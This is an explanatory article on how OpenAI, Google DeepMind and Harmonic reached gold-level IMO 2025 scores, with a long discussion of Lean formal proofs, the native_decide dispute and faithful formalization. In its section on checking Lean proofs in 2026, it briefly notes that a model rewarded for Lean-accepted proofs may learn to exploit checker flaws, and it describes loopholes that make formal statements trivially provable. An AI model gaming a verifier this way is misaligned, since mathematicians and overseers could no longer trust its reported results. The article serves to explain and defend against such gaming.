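# Formal and natural-language AI golds at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

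## Three gold-level results and how each was obtained

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics competition for school students, first held in Romania in 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, who sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. Every problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Contestants have to write proofs, not just give answers, and a proof can run to several pages.

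In July 2025, three companies reported that their AI systems had scored 35 on the 2025 Olympiad problems, the gold-medal cutoff. All three systems solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used language models that wrote proofs in English, which people then graded. Harmonic, which builds AI for mathematics, used Aristotle, a system whose proofs a computer program can check step by step.

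### The contest and its scores

*IMO 2024 and 2025*, by the coordinator Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance (2025), describes how human scripts are graded through a process called coordination. Before the exam, the coordinators, who are the official graders, write a confidential marking scheme for each problem that fixes how many points each kind of partial progress earns. Afterwards, the coordinators and the leaders of each national team read that team's scripts, then meet to agree on a score. Coordinators jokingly call this an "organized fight", with the leaders as defence attorneys, though Chen found it friendlier in practice.

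In 2025, 72 students won gold, 104 won silver and 145 won bronze, according to the IMO's *Results* page. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) uses the same figures. *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, incorrectly reported 67 golds among 630 contestants. The figure of 67 had already appeared on 19 July in an online discussion, Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025).

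The jury awarded 72 golds, to 11.4% of contestants, which is a higher share than usual. Under the IMO's regulations, about half the contestants get a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so gold normally goes to about one contestant in twelve. But scores are whole numbers and there are no tie-breaks. Only 26 students scored above 35, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), which leaves 46 on exactly 35, so the jury had to choose between awarding 26 golds and 72.

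Many of those 46 students probably had the same scorecard as the machines. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) shows that all three British gold medallists did, with seven points on each of the first five problems and zero on the last. Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can go on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column keeps exactly one uncovered square. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that six students got full marks on it and 55 more got some points, so 569 of the 630 got none. Chen thought Problems 1 to 5 "surprisingly accessible" and Problem 6 brutal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) similarly noted that an IMO usually has two hard problems and this one had only one.

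Given that gap in difficulty, a strong entrant of almost any kind would score 35, so the three equal scores are weak evidence that the systems were equally good. Losing a single point on any of the five problems would have meant a score of 34 and a silver medal.

### Proofs for readers and proofs for a computer

A natural-language (or informal) proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical English, with symbols where they help. For example, a whole number added to itself is always even because n + n = 2n, and 2n is even. The reader fills in the rest, such as what "even" means and why the equation holds. In a proof of a contest problem, the reader has to fill in much more, and has to judge whether each gap is one that any competent person could fill or one that contains the real difficulty.

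A formal proof leaves no such gaps, because its author writes it in a language whose every step a program can check. The language that Harmonic used is Lean, a proof assistant, which is a programming language and a checker for mathematics in one. Here is the same claim in Lean:

```lean
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The first line formally states that for every natural number n there is some k with n + n = 2k. The second line proves this by taking k to be n, then calling omega, a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic, to establish that n + n = 2n. Lean passes the finished proof to its kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects it. If the first line had a 3 in place of the 2, Lean would reject the file. Readers can trust the proof without reading the second line, but someone has to read the first because it determines what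 has been proved.

Until 2025, the best AI results at the IMO were formal ones. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems for 28 points, a silver-medal score one point below gold. According to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, human experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days.

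### OpenAI's announcement and the request to wait

Contestants took the 2025 exam on 15 and 16 July on Australia's Sunshine Coast, and the closing ceremony was on 19 July. That evening, local time, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on X that an experimental reasoning model had scored 35 points. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the post. Wei said the model worked under the same rules as the contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours, the official problem statements, and no tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently, then agreed unanimously on the scores.

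Wei and his colleagues Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown gave more detail in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. OpenAI hired the graders from outside the company. The three spent about two months on the final push, on top of other teams' work. The model thought for hours, using a good deal of parallel computation, but Brown would say only that the techniques were general-purpose. The team "threw a lot of compute" at Problem 6, Hsu said, and the model eventually returned "No answer" instead of a made-up proof. Wei called the style of the proofs "a little atrocious". The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite them for readability but posted the originals.

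Brown also wrote that OpenAI had collected and curated high-quality mathematical data for training, but that the model did not look anything up during the test. Readers copied his posts into Jiang's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025).

The timing of the announcement caused trouble immediately. Brown said that he had spoken beforehand to someone on the IMO's board, who asked him to wait until after the award ceremony, and that nobody asked him to wait longer. He said the post went up at about 6 p.m. local time. This is consistent with the scheduled ceremony start of 4 p.m. in VOV's *Strong medal finish puts Vietnam 9th at International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), and with a volunteer grader's recollection in *IMO 2025* (2025) that the post came within an hour of the students receiving their medals. However, *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*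 (2025) cites a coordinator for the claim that OpenAI posted before the ceremony. The ceremony may have been confused with the closing party later that evening, which the coordinator Joseph Myers named when he complained about the timing.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's conduct whose posts appear in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), wrote that the companies cooperating with the IMO met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. Reuters reported the same date. Myers, who had talked to the IMO's secretary general at the party, said the coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week, and reported a feeling that announcing sooner was "rude and inappropriate". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the board had made its request to "all AI labs".

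So the conflict is over whom the IMO had asked. OpenAI was not one of the cooperating companies. Brown said that the IMO had emailed about two months earlier to propose a formal version of the contest in Lean, that OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and that nobody offered a natural-language version. Both companies may well have reported honestly what they had heard. It is fair to question whether OpenAI should have asked more people. The grader in *IMO 2025* was plainly disappointed, and not only with OpenAI. At the dinner after the ceremony, employees of another AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

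### Google DeepMind on 21 July, Harmonic on 28 July

DeepMind brought its announcement forward to Monday 21 July. Willison repeated a rumour that Google's publicists had been holding up the announcement, then corrected himself. Hassabis said DeepMind had waited out of respect for the board's request and now had permission to publish.

DeepMind's system was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the Gemini model explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before it answers. Luong and Lockhart reported 35 points, with full marks on five problems. IMO coordinators graded the proofs by the same criteria as the students' scripts. The model read the official problem descriptions and wrote its proofs in English, without any translation. It did so "within the 4.5-hour competition time limit". That phrase has puzzled some readers because the contest has two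 4.5-hour sessions. One reader in Jiang's discussion took it to mean that Gemini had used only one of them.

DeepMind's preparation was more specific to the contest than OpenAI's, at least as the two companies described it. DeepMind trained this version with new reinforcement-learning methods (training by reward) on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. It also gave the model access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints on approaching IMO problems to its instructions.

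Harmonic kept to the 28 July announcement date. Its post, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, came with the proofs, which "did not require human checking since they were formally verified". A later paper, *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025), gives a fuller account. Staff translated each problem into a formal statement by hand, which the team stressed was the only human formalization in the process. Aristotle then searched for a proof, guided by informal reasoning.

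Some of the problems are "determine" problems, which ask for an unknown value and a proof that it is right. Problem 3, for example, defines a class of functions and asks for the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every function f in the class and every n. The answer is 4. A Lean statement must contain a specific value before it can be proved, so for these problems a language model with basic programming tools first proposed candidate answers. Problem 2, the geometry problem, went to a separate solver that works outside Lean, though the team still required a machine-verified solution.

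Aristotle needed heavy computation. The search used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, and many copies of the reasoning process ran in parallel. The team retrained the model on its own partial results between failed attempts. The paper *Aristotle* does not report a time limit or the total computing power used.

Like Harmonic, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, entered a system that writes proofs in Lean, Seed-Prover. ByteDance first reported 30 points, a silver-medal score, with four complete proofs, then reached five with further search after the contest. According to *Aristotle*, the main difference in method is that Seed-Prover drafts a whole proof and revises it until Lean accepts it, whereas Harmonic's Aristotle builds its proof a step at a time.

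### The test conditions side by side

| System | Form of the problems | Human translation | Who supplied the answers to "determine" problems | Time limit | Tools | Compute | Who judged the proofs | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | Official statements | None | The model | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | None | Hours of thinking, partly in parallel; amount not disclosed | Three former IMO medallists, hired by OpenAI | Unedited proofs for Problems 1–5 |
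| Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | Official statements | None | The model | 4.5-hour competition limit | None; general hints and a collection of solutions supplied | Parallel thinking; amount not disclosed | IMO coordinators | Proofs for Problems 1–5 |
| Aristotle | Formal statements | Every problem, by hand | A language model with programming tools | Not disclosed | Lean, code execution, a geometry solver | Model of over 200 billion parameters, many parallel runs; total not disclosed | Lean; machine verification for the geometry problem | Lean statements and proofs for Problems 1–5 |

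Nobody outside the companies can determine how much compute the systems used. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said in the closing-day statement that the IMO "cannot validate the methods, including the amount of compute used", and that it also couldn't validate the extent of human involvement or whether the results could be reproduced. He did say that a correct proof is valid, whoever or whatever produced it. Luong and Lockhart similarly noted that the IMO had confirmed that DeepMind's answers were complete and correct, but had not reviewed the system or process behind them.

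Prompts are a smaller gap, though possibly an important one. DeepMind said only that its hints were general. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a coordinator asked whether the companies had posted their exact prompts, because a few added words can make these problems much easier. The coordinator wrote that including the number 6 anywhere in the prompt for Problem 4 would count as cheating.

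## The case for machine-checked proofs: what Lean's acceptance guarantees

Harmonic argues for formal proof on the grounds that checking a complicated English proof can be almost as hard as finding it. In its July announcement, Harmonic called this the "verification problem". As AI systems produce more text and code, their users spend less time making things and more time checking the output. In mathematics, Lean can do that checking.

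IMO coordinators have an easier job than this argument supposes, since they already know how to solve the problem and have a marking scheme. The argument is stronger for new theorems and for proofs that nobody would willingly read, such as Aristotle's. Meiburg (2025), in *Harmonic*, posted a link to Aristotle's proofs on Zulip, the chat forum of Lean's users, on the day of the announcement. In the discussion there, Justin Asher counted 96,000 characters in the proof of Problem 1 and 98,000 in that of Problem 5. The longest IMO solution he found in the archive of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, had 47,000. Joseph Myers, who wrote that solution, pointed out that reviewers had helped to shorten the archive's proofs. A computer can check proofs as long as Aristotle's without difficulty.

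### How Aristotle builds a proof

Aristotle starts from the formal statement of a problem and works towards a proof in stages:

1. A language model writes an informal proof in English.
2. The model splits that proof into lemmas, which are smaller claims that together give the result.
3. It translates the statement of each lemma into Lean. If a translation contains an error, such as an undefined name, Lean's compiler returns a message and the model tries again.
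4. This produces a sketch, a Lean file in which the word `sorry` marks each missing proof. A search program takes up the gaps one at a time. At each point it has a goal and a list of known facts, and it tries tactics, which are commands that turn a goal into simpler ones. The attempts branch into a tree, and a lemma is proved once some set of branches leaves no goal open.
5. If some lemmas resist, the model revises the sketch in the light of what failed, and the cycle starts again, with retraining between attempts.

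Nobody had to check the model's translations of the lemmas, because a mistranslated lemma cannot make the final theorem false. Either the search fails to prove the lemma, or the lemma is true and may or may not help with the proof.

Problem 4 shows what the translation into Lean can catch. It asks for every possible first term of an infinite sequence of positive integers in which each later term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors (divisors other than the number itself) of the term before. The proper divisors of 6 are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6, so a sequence that starts at 6 stays there forever. If the first term is 15, the next is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. But 9 has only two proper divisors, so the sequence cannot continue, and 15 is not a possible first term.

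One of Aristotle's English drafts reached a case where the next term is smaller than the current one. From that one drop, the draft concluded that the sequence would be strictly decreasing from then on, and that it must therefore settle at a constant value. Neither step works as written. A sequence can fall once and rise later, and a strictly decreasing sequence never becomes constant. The draft had used "decreasing" in three senses, which look quite different in Lean:

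```lean
∀ n, a (n + 1) < a n    -- falls at every step
∀ n, a (n + 1) ≤ a n    -- never rises
∃ n, a (n + 1) < a n    -- falls at some step
```

Proving the last line is not enough to prove the first, because we must also show that the drop repeats. This is easy for odd terms. All the divisors of an odd number are odd, so the next term is a sum of three odd numbers and is odd too. It is also smaller, because the three largest proper divisors are at most a third, a fifth and a seventh of the number, so their sum is at most about 68% of it. The terms would therefore have to keep falling forever, which is impossible for positive integers.

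Aristotle fixed this error and some related ones while formalizing the draft, and kept the main idea. The English comments in the finished Lean file follow the corrected argument. Harmonic chose this example, so it does not show how many drafts were beyond repair. Still, a human reader who knew the solution could easily have missed the error, because the underlying idea was sound.

The same strictness can catch mistakes in human work. Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters of the Lean version of mathematician Terence Tao's real analysis textbook. Aristotle found four exercises that were false as written, and a counterexample for each.

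Formalization also affects which proof the system finds. Problem 1 is about lines through points in a triangular grid, and a typical human solution uses the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle. This is obvious from a picture but tedious to state and prove in Lean. Aristotle avoided it with an algebraic argument about permutations that leave nothing in its original place. Harmonic's team noted that this argument was unlike most human proofs they had seen.

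### What the kernel checks

In Lean, a finished proof is a mathematical object, and a theorem's statement describes the kind of object that would prove it. Tactics such as omega are programs that build these objects. The kernel then checks the object from the beginning to see that it fits the statement, without relying on the tactics or the AI that chose them. An accidental bug in a tactic can therefore waste time or make a proof fail, but the kernel should reject any faulty object that results.

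Every proof has to start somewhere, and ordinary Lean mathematics allows three axioms:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once a mathematician has grouped them into classes, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become one fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one. With the help of the other two, it also yields the rule that every statement is either true or false.

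Mathematicians use all three ideas without comment, so a proof that depends on nothing else is as secure as ordinary mathematics, provided the kernel works.

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those its lemmas depend on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the blue double check marks in Lean's editor show that the kernel has accepted a theorem's proof, but that they appear even if the proof uses an earlier, unfinished theorem. In that case the list includes `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. Any other unfamiliar name means that the author has added an assumption. Harmonic's software ran a check of this kind on every proof it found.

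### The dispute over native_decide

On 29 July, the day after Harmonic published its proofs, Martin Dvořák pointed out in the Zulip discussion that the proof of Problem 3 and both published proofs of Problem 4 used a fourth axiom. It came from `native_decide`, a command for steps that are pure calculation. The kernel can calculate by unfolding definitions, which is slow. `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer, sometimes thousands of times faster. But this means trusting Lean's compiler, a far larger program than the kernel, as well as all the faster code that Lean's libraries substitute for definitions. If any of that code gives a different result from the definition it replaces, `native_decide` can prove something false.

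Meiburg, who had worked on Aristotle, counted the uses on 3 August:

| Proof | Uses | What the command calculated | Could the kernel have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | 1 | That 2 divides 8 exactly three times | No |
| Problem 4, first proof | 4 | That the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements; three results that involve sorting a set | Only the size of the set |
| Problem 4, second proof | 11 | Ten counts of how often a prime divides a number; one prime factorization | No |

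The kernel can confirm that 8 = 2 × 2 × 2, but the proof of Problem 3 used Mathlib's general function for counting how often a prime divides a number, which the kernel can't evaluate. Mathlib defines that function through a search for the smallest number with a certain property. The search repeatedly calls itself, and a separate proof guarantees that it ends. To evaluate the function, the kernel would have to evaluate that proof as well, and it gets stuck. The sorting function has the same problem. An ordinary proof can avoid this by reasoning about the function instead of running it.

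Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, had reviewed the uses by hand on the morning of 29 July and thought they looked correct, but agreed with the others that AI-generated proofs should not contain them. Two of the calculations were "not reassuring" because, when run, they triggered an internal error and continued with a default value. Bhavik Mehta and Myers traced this to the formal statement of Problem 4, which read list items with an operation that returns a default if the item doesn't exist. Mehta also noticed that the standard command for building Harmonic's repository did not check any of the solutions, although Dvořák had built everything successfully on his own computer.

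Myers took the strictest view, arguing that a proof that needs human review is an informal solution, however much of it is in Lean. He would count a proof as formally verified only if the kernel accepts it on the three standard axioms. He compared `native_decide` to `sorry`, which is useful while a proof is being written but doesn't belong in the final version. Niels Voss was more lenient. He would treat `native_decide` like an unfinished step wherever someone might be trying to cheat, but would accept the AI's solution if a trivial edit could remove the command.

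Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied that `native_decide` was a very powerful tactic that the company was "not too eager" to give up. He said Harmonic rarely found errors in it and reported any it found to Lean's developers. He added that the company could switch it off for any run with little loss of performance, but did not think training a model to reason required that much caution.

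That policy is reasonable for training, but it is harder to reconcile with the announcement's promise of proofs that needed no human checking and were verified "down to foundational axioms". Morrison's review was a human check, and relying on the compiler means trusting more than the foundational axioms. Nobody in the discussion doubted the arithmetic.

In December 2025, *Automated verification of native_decide*, by the pseudonymous Lean user GasStationManager (2025), described an AI agent that replaces each use of the `native_decide` command with an ordinary Lean proof of the same fact. The agent eventually succeeded on all of Aristotle's IMO proofs that it tried. Harmonic itself does not seem to have removed the command by then, since its published proofs still served as test material. Morrison was still calling for AI companies to turn the command off by default.

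### The geometry solution

Aristotle's main search played no part in solving Problem 2. Harmonic described its repository as containing Lean proofs for Problems 1 to 5, but the file for Problem 2 is plain text. *Part 7. Aristotle prover*, a tutorial on geometry software, links to the file and notes that the proof looks like a geometric deduction, not a Lean script. Harmonic's *Introducing Yuclid+Newclid 3.0* identifies the two programs that solved the problem. Yuclid is a fast engine that derives new facts about a diagram from known ones, and it works with Newclid, which builds on AlphaGeometry. When they can deduce nothing more, an AI model suggests extra points to add to the diagram.

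So a program did check that each step of the solution follows from the engine's rules of geometry, but the kernel did not check the solution. Myers addressed such proofs in the Zulip discussion. Systems of this type, including AlphaGeometry in 2024, take some facts from a diagram, such as the order of points on a line or the direction of an angle, so by Myers's standard their solutions are informal too. Compfiles' *International Mathematical Olympiad 2025, Problem 2* states the problem in Lean, but it still had no proof in March 2026.

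By Myers's standard, Harmonic had formally verified only two of its five solutions in July 2025, those to Problems 1 and 5. The proofs of Problems 3 and 4 also depended on the compiler, and the proof of Problem 2 also depended on the geometry engine. All five are probably correct, but "formally verified" covered three levels of assurance that Harmonic's announcement did not distinguish.

### How to check a Lean proof in 2026

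Lean's official advice has since become much stricter. The Lean Language Reference now separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit flaws in the software. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. Even without bad intentions, a model rewarded in training for every proof that Lean accepts may learn to exploit a flaw in the checker as readily as to prove the theorem.

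For such proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. The AI or person offering a proof then submits a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful code can do no damage, and exports the proof to be checked outside it. It then confirms that the statement and all its definitions match the challenge exactly, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

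In its strictest mode, comparator uses several independently written kernels. Lean now ships with its official kernel, two formally verified kernels, a partially verified one called lean4lean, and nanoda, which is written in Rust. A bug in one kernel would let a false proof through only if all the others shared it.

Lean has also changed how it reports native calculation. One general axiom used to cover every use of `native_decide`, so the list of axioms looked the same whether a proof used it once or eleven times. In February, Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each calculation would get its own axiom. This took effect in Lean 4.29, and version 4.35 removed the old machinery. Under these rules, the second proof of Problem 4 would list eleven extra axioms, and a reviewer could see exactly which facts to check. However, someone still has to read the list. Trail of Bits' *A “proof”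 of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that relied on native calculation. Lean accepted it, but its list of axioms revealed the problem.

Even the strictest check depends on some assumptions. Those listed in the manual include that Lean's logic is sound, the sandbox is secure, comparator itself is correct and the kernels don't all share a bug. These are fairly safe to assume, because many people test the same software. Another listed assumption is that the challenge file expresses what its author meant. This has to be checked separately for every theorem, and no kernel can check it.

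### Lean proofs of new research

Lean proofs have spread from contests to research. In late 2025, Aristotle produced one for a variant of a problem posed by Paul Erdős, though *Part 7. Aristotle prover* mentions reports that the variant was easier than the original. That December, Rute (2025) observed in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that amateurs were starting to offer Lean proofs as evidence that their work was correct. Professional mathematicians were doing something similar outside their own fields, often using AI to write the Lean. The AI formalization leaderboard on Lean's website now requires solutions to pass comparator but not to be readable.

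OpenAI, which had turned down a Lean version of the 2025 contest, now publishes Lean proofs too. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs and a promise of more. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The release also reported how many problems the model had attempted. Myers had asked Harmonic for this kind of disclosure in July 2025, arguing that successes mean little if nobody knows the number of failures.

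A check by Lean is more useful for these results than for an Olympiad problem. An open problem has no marking scheme or known solution to compare a new proof with, and perhaps only a handful of people could referee the proof. With a Lean version, those people can concentrate on whether the theorem and its definitions are the right ones. Where OpenAI has not yet supplied one, they still have to check the written argument line by line.

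## Whether the formal statements were the problems that were set

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the problem on the exam paper, because the exam paper is in English, so someone who can read both has to compare them. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the original problem. Lean users call an unfaithful one a misformalization.

Only the formal statements, which Harmonic's staff wrote by hand, need a human reader, and they are short. The statement of Problem 3 takes up three lines, while its proof runs to several hundred.

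### Problem 3 in Lean

In the official IMO paper, a function f from the positive integers to the positive integers is "bonza" if f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b. The bound f(n) ≤ cn has to hold for every bonza function f and every positive integer n.

The proof that the smallest c is 4 has two parts. The first is an example. Aristotle used the function f that equals 1 at odd numbers, 4 at numbers that are twice an odd number, and 16 at multiples of 4. This function is bonza and f(4) = 16, so c must be at least 4. The second part, which is much longer, shows that f(n) is at most 4n for every bonza function f.

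Without its type annotations, the statement in Harmonic's repository amounts to this:

```lean
Bonza f ↔ ∀ a b, b ^ a ≡ f b ^ f a [MOD f a]
IsLeast {c : ℝ | ∀ f, Bonza f → ∀ n, f n ≤ c * n} 4
```

The first line defines a bonza function as one for which bᵃ and f(b)^f(a) leave the same remainder when divided by f(a). The second line states that 4 is the least real number c that satisfies the bound. This translation could go wrong in at least three ways. Harmonic avoided them all, but a reader has to check for errors like these.

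A translator who followed the English closely would write the condition with a minus sign. But Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 gives 0. Under that definition, f(n) = n² would wrongly count as bonza. Here f(b)^f(a) is b^(2a²), which is never smaller than bᵃ, so the difference is always 0, and every positive integer divides 0. With ordinary subtraction, n² fails at a = 3 and b = 2, because 9 does not divide 8 − 4⁹ = −262,136. Since n² eventually exceeds cn for any fixed c, no c would work under the faulty definition, and the theorem would be false. Harmonic's version avoids this by comparing remainders instead of subtracting.

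A translator could also omit the word "smallest". Every bonza function satisfies f(n) ≤ 4n, so it also satisfies f(n) ≤ 5n. If the formal statement asked only for a bound, a system could answer 5 and Lean would accept the proof, but a coordinator would not give it full marks. `IsLeast` prevents this by requiring a proof that the bound holds with 4 and with no smaller constant.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, pointed out a third difficulty, which is a loophole. If the formal statement leaves the answer blank for the machine to fill in, Lean doesn't require a numeral there. The machine could define c as the greatest lower bound of all the numbers that satisfy the condition, which only restates the question. For Problem 3, it would still have to do real work to prove that some bound exists, but it wouldn't have to find that the answer is 4.

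The same trick works even better on other problems. Problem 4 asks for all possible first terms of a sequence, so the machine could answer "the set of all possible first terms" and would only have to prove that this set equals itself. Problem 6, by far the hardest of the contest as it was set, asks for the smallest number of tiles in a certain arrangement. The machine could answer "the smallest such number" and would only have to show that one arrangement exists, because any non-empty set of natural numbers has a smallest member. Placing a single-square tile on every square off the diagonal would do.

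The subtraction mistake is the least dangerous of the three because it makes the theorem false. Aristotle could not have proved it, and might well have disproved it, since *Aristotle* describes a search that also tries to prove the negation of each goal. The other two mistakes make the theorem too easy, and Lean gives no warning of that, so a successful proof does not rule them out.

### Where the answers came from

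Buzzard's loophole arises only in "determine" problems, where the translator must either put an answer in the statement or leave a blank for it. All five non-geometry problems in 2025 were of this type, as Myers (2025) noted in *IMO 2025 problem statements* when he published his own Lean versions on 16 July. His files left separate blanks for the answer and the proof.

Lean users call this "hard mode", as opposed to "easy mode", in which the statement already contains the answer. In the discussion of Myers's post, Jason Rute said that some people prefer to call the harder version "standard mode", since contestants also have to find the answer themselves. Many benchmarks used easy mode at the time. PutnamBench, a collection of university contest problems, ranked results in the two modes separately, and a participant noted that the hard mode ranking was still empty.

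The statements in Harmonic's files contained the answers. Within two hours of the announcement, Joseph Myers asked in the discussion that Meiburg had started whether Aristotle had been given the problems in easy mode. Achim replied the next day that a separate system had proposed the answers. The Lean prover received the final answer from that system but none of the reasoning behind it. He said Harmonic had nothing more to share about how the separate system worked.

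Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, followed up on 31 July by asking whether the separate system had written the whole statement files or only proposed values for people to put into them, and how long each stage had taken. Nobody from Harmonic answered her in that discussion. The October paper largely settled the first question by stating that people had translated the problems. It gave no timings, and it did not report how many candidate answers the separate system proposed or how Harmonic chose among them.

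So "easy mode" is a fair description of the Lean prover's task, but not that of Harmonic's whole system. Harmonic says no person supplied an answer. DeepMind had taken a similar approach in 2024. Rute recalled that DeepMind used Gemini to generate candidate answers and translated them into Lean automatically. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one and could usually eliminate the wrong ones quickly.

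Finding the answers was probably not the main difficulty in 2025 either. On 17 July, Andy Jiang observed in the discussion of Myers's post that publicly available language models were already getting the right answers at least sometimes, except on Problem 6. The Lean statement that Achim posted for that problem has a blank where the answer should go, so it is unclear whether Aristotle had the right number and failed to prove it, or never had it.

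### Defects in the published files

Two days after the announcement, Bhavik Mehta reported that the theorem statements in Harmonic's solution files did not match those in the separate statement files. Lean checks the statement in the solution file, so someone who read only the statement file could approve a different theorem from the one Lean had checked. Mehta did not claim that any of the differences changed the meaning. In a later copy of Harmonic's repository, the two versions agree for Problem 3, Problem 5 and the second solution to Problem 4.

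Mehta's other complaint was that the default build skipped the solutions, which concerns whether the proofs had been checked, not what they proved. The later copy imports the solutions, but one import capitalizes a letter that is lowercase in the file's name, which would stop the build on a typical Linux machine.

The unsafe list access in Problem 4 could have been more serious. Harmonic's statement adds up a term's three largest proper divisors by reading them from a sorted list, where a missing item defaults to 0. The number 25, for example, cannot start a valid sequence because its only proper divisors are 5 and 1. But if Lean treated the missing third divisor as 0, the next term would be 5 + 1 + 0 = 6, every later term would also be 6, and 25 would wrongly count as a possible first term.

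Harmonic's statement avoids this because it separately requires every term to have at least three proper divisors, which excludes 25 and guarantees that all three list items exist. The list access is therefore poor style but harmless. Myers said he had not warned against such operations in his conventions because it had not occurred to him that anyone would use them in a problem statement.

Problem 5 required more interpretation. Two players, Alice and Bazza, take turns choosing numbers subject to certain limits, and a player who has no legal choice loses. In Harmonic's version, a strategy always produces a number, and the first player to produce an illegal one loses. A player can therefore lose by choosing an illegal number while legal ones remain, which can't happen in the original game. This doesn't change who can force a win, because a player gains nothing by choosing an illegal number.

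None of the reported defects seems to have made a theorem unfaithful. But showing this for Problem 4 took some mathematics, and a reader of Harmonic's announcement would not have known there was anything to check.

### Why there was no common Lean version

A common set of Lean statements would have saved some of this work and made the systems easier to compare. Two faithful translations of a problem can differ greatly in difficulty. Harmonic's version of Problem 1 describes lines by equations in coordinates. Myers's version uses the general notion of a line in Euclidean space, and he expected that human solvers working from it would need to add supporting results to Mathlib. In the discussion Jiang started before the contest, Buzzard worried that teams could choose their own formalization and might privately try several until their machine made progress on one. There is no evidence that Harmonic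 did this.

Buzzard emailed the organizers well before the contest to suggest an official Lean translation, but said they never replied. Myers, who in June also knew of no plan for an official translation, published his own versions along with *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, which encourages other translators to document their choices. He wrote on 16 July that companies reporting formal results without a shared version would have earned criticism for "evading comparability of their results". ByteDance and Harmonic both later used their own formal statements.

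When Myers asked Harmonic why, Achim replied that there had been no official AI competition and therefore no official Lean statements. He suggested the IMO could organize this the following year if it was interested. Myers agreed that the testing was not a competition, but he believed the IMO had been ready to help. At the start of the event, the chief coordinator had asked him about providing Lean versions, and a few days later the conclusion was that all the AI companies wanted the problems only in English.

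These accounts are compatible, since the IMO may well have been willing to supply Lean statements without ever publishing any. Noam Brown's recollection that the IMO had proposed a Lean contest to OpenAI also supports Myers. It is unclear whether anyone made the same offer to Harmonic, which had an obvious use for a Lean version, and Achim didn't say.

### How often formal statements go wrong

Harmonic had found faulty formal statements in MiniF2F, a standard benchmark of 488 formal problems taken from school competitions and from school and undergraduate courses. Harmonic's *One month in* announced a corrected version with fixes to "many incorrect formalizations". Translation into Lean had made several of the original statements trivial or impossible to prove. Such errors affect any score on the benchmark, because a system gets easy credit for trivial statements and none for impossible ones.

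Even experts make these mistakes. Four exercises in Terence Tao's Lean textbook were false. Aristotle proved all the other exercises it tried and found that two of them included an unnecessary condition. As with the subtraction mistake in Problem 3, the false exercises were discovered because the machine could not prove them.

A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove can go unnoticed for longer. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes one from a project on the prime number theorem. An inequality contained n^(3/2), but the Lean version used natural-number division, which rounds down, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n. AlphaProof quickly proved the resulting inequality, which was not the one the project needed. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written the formal statement. It compiled and "looked" right, and Tao blamed himself for not reviewing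 it carefully enough.

A person proving the inequality might have wondered why it was so easy, but Tao pointed out that an automated prover may not flag this. He considered the incident a minor delay, because the misstated lemma would have caused trouble as soon as someone tried to use it in the larger proof. That safeguard applies only to intermediate results, since no later step would expose a misstated final theorem.

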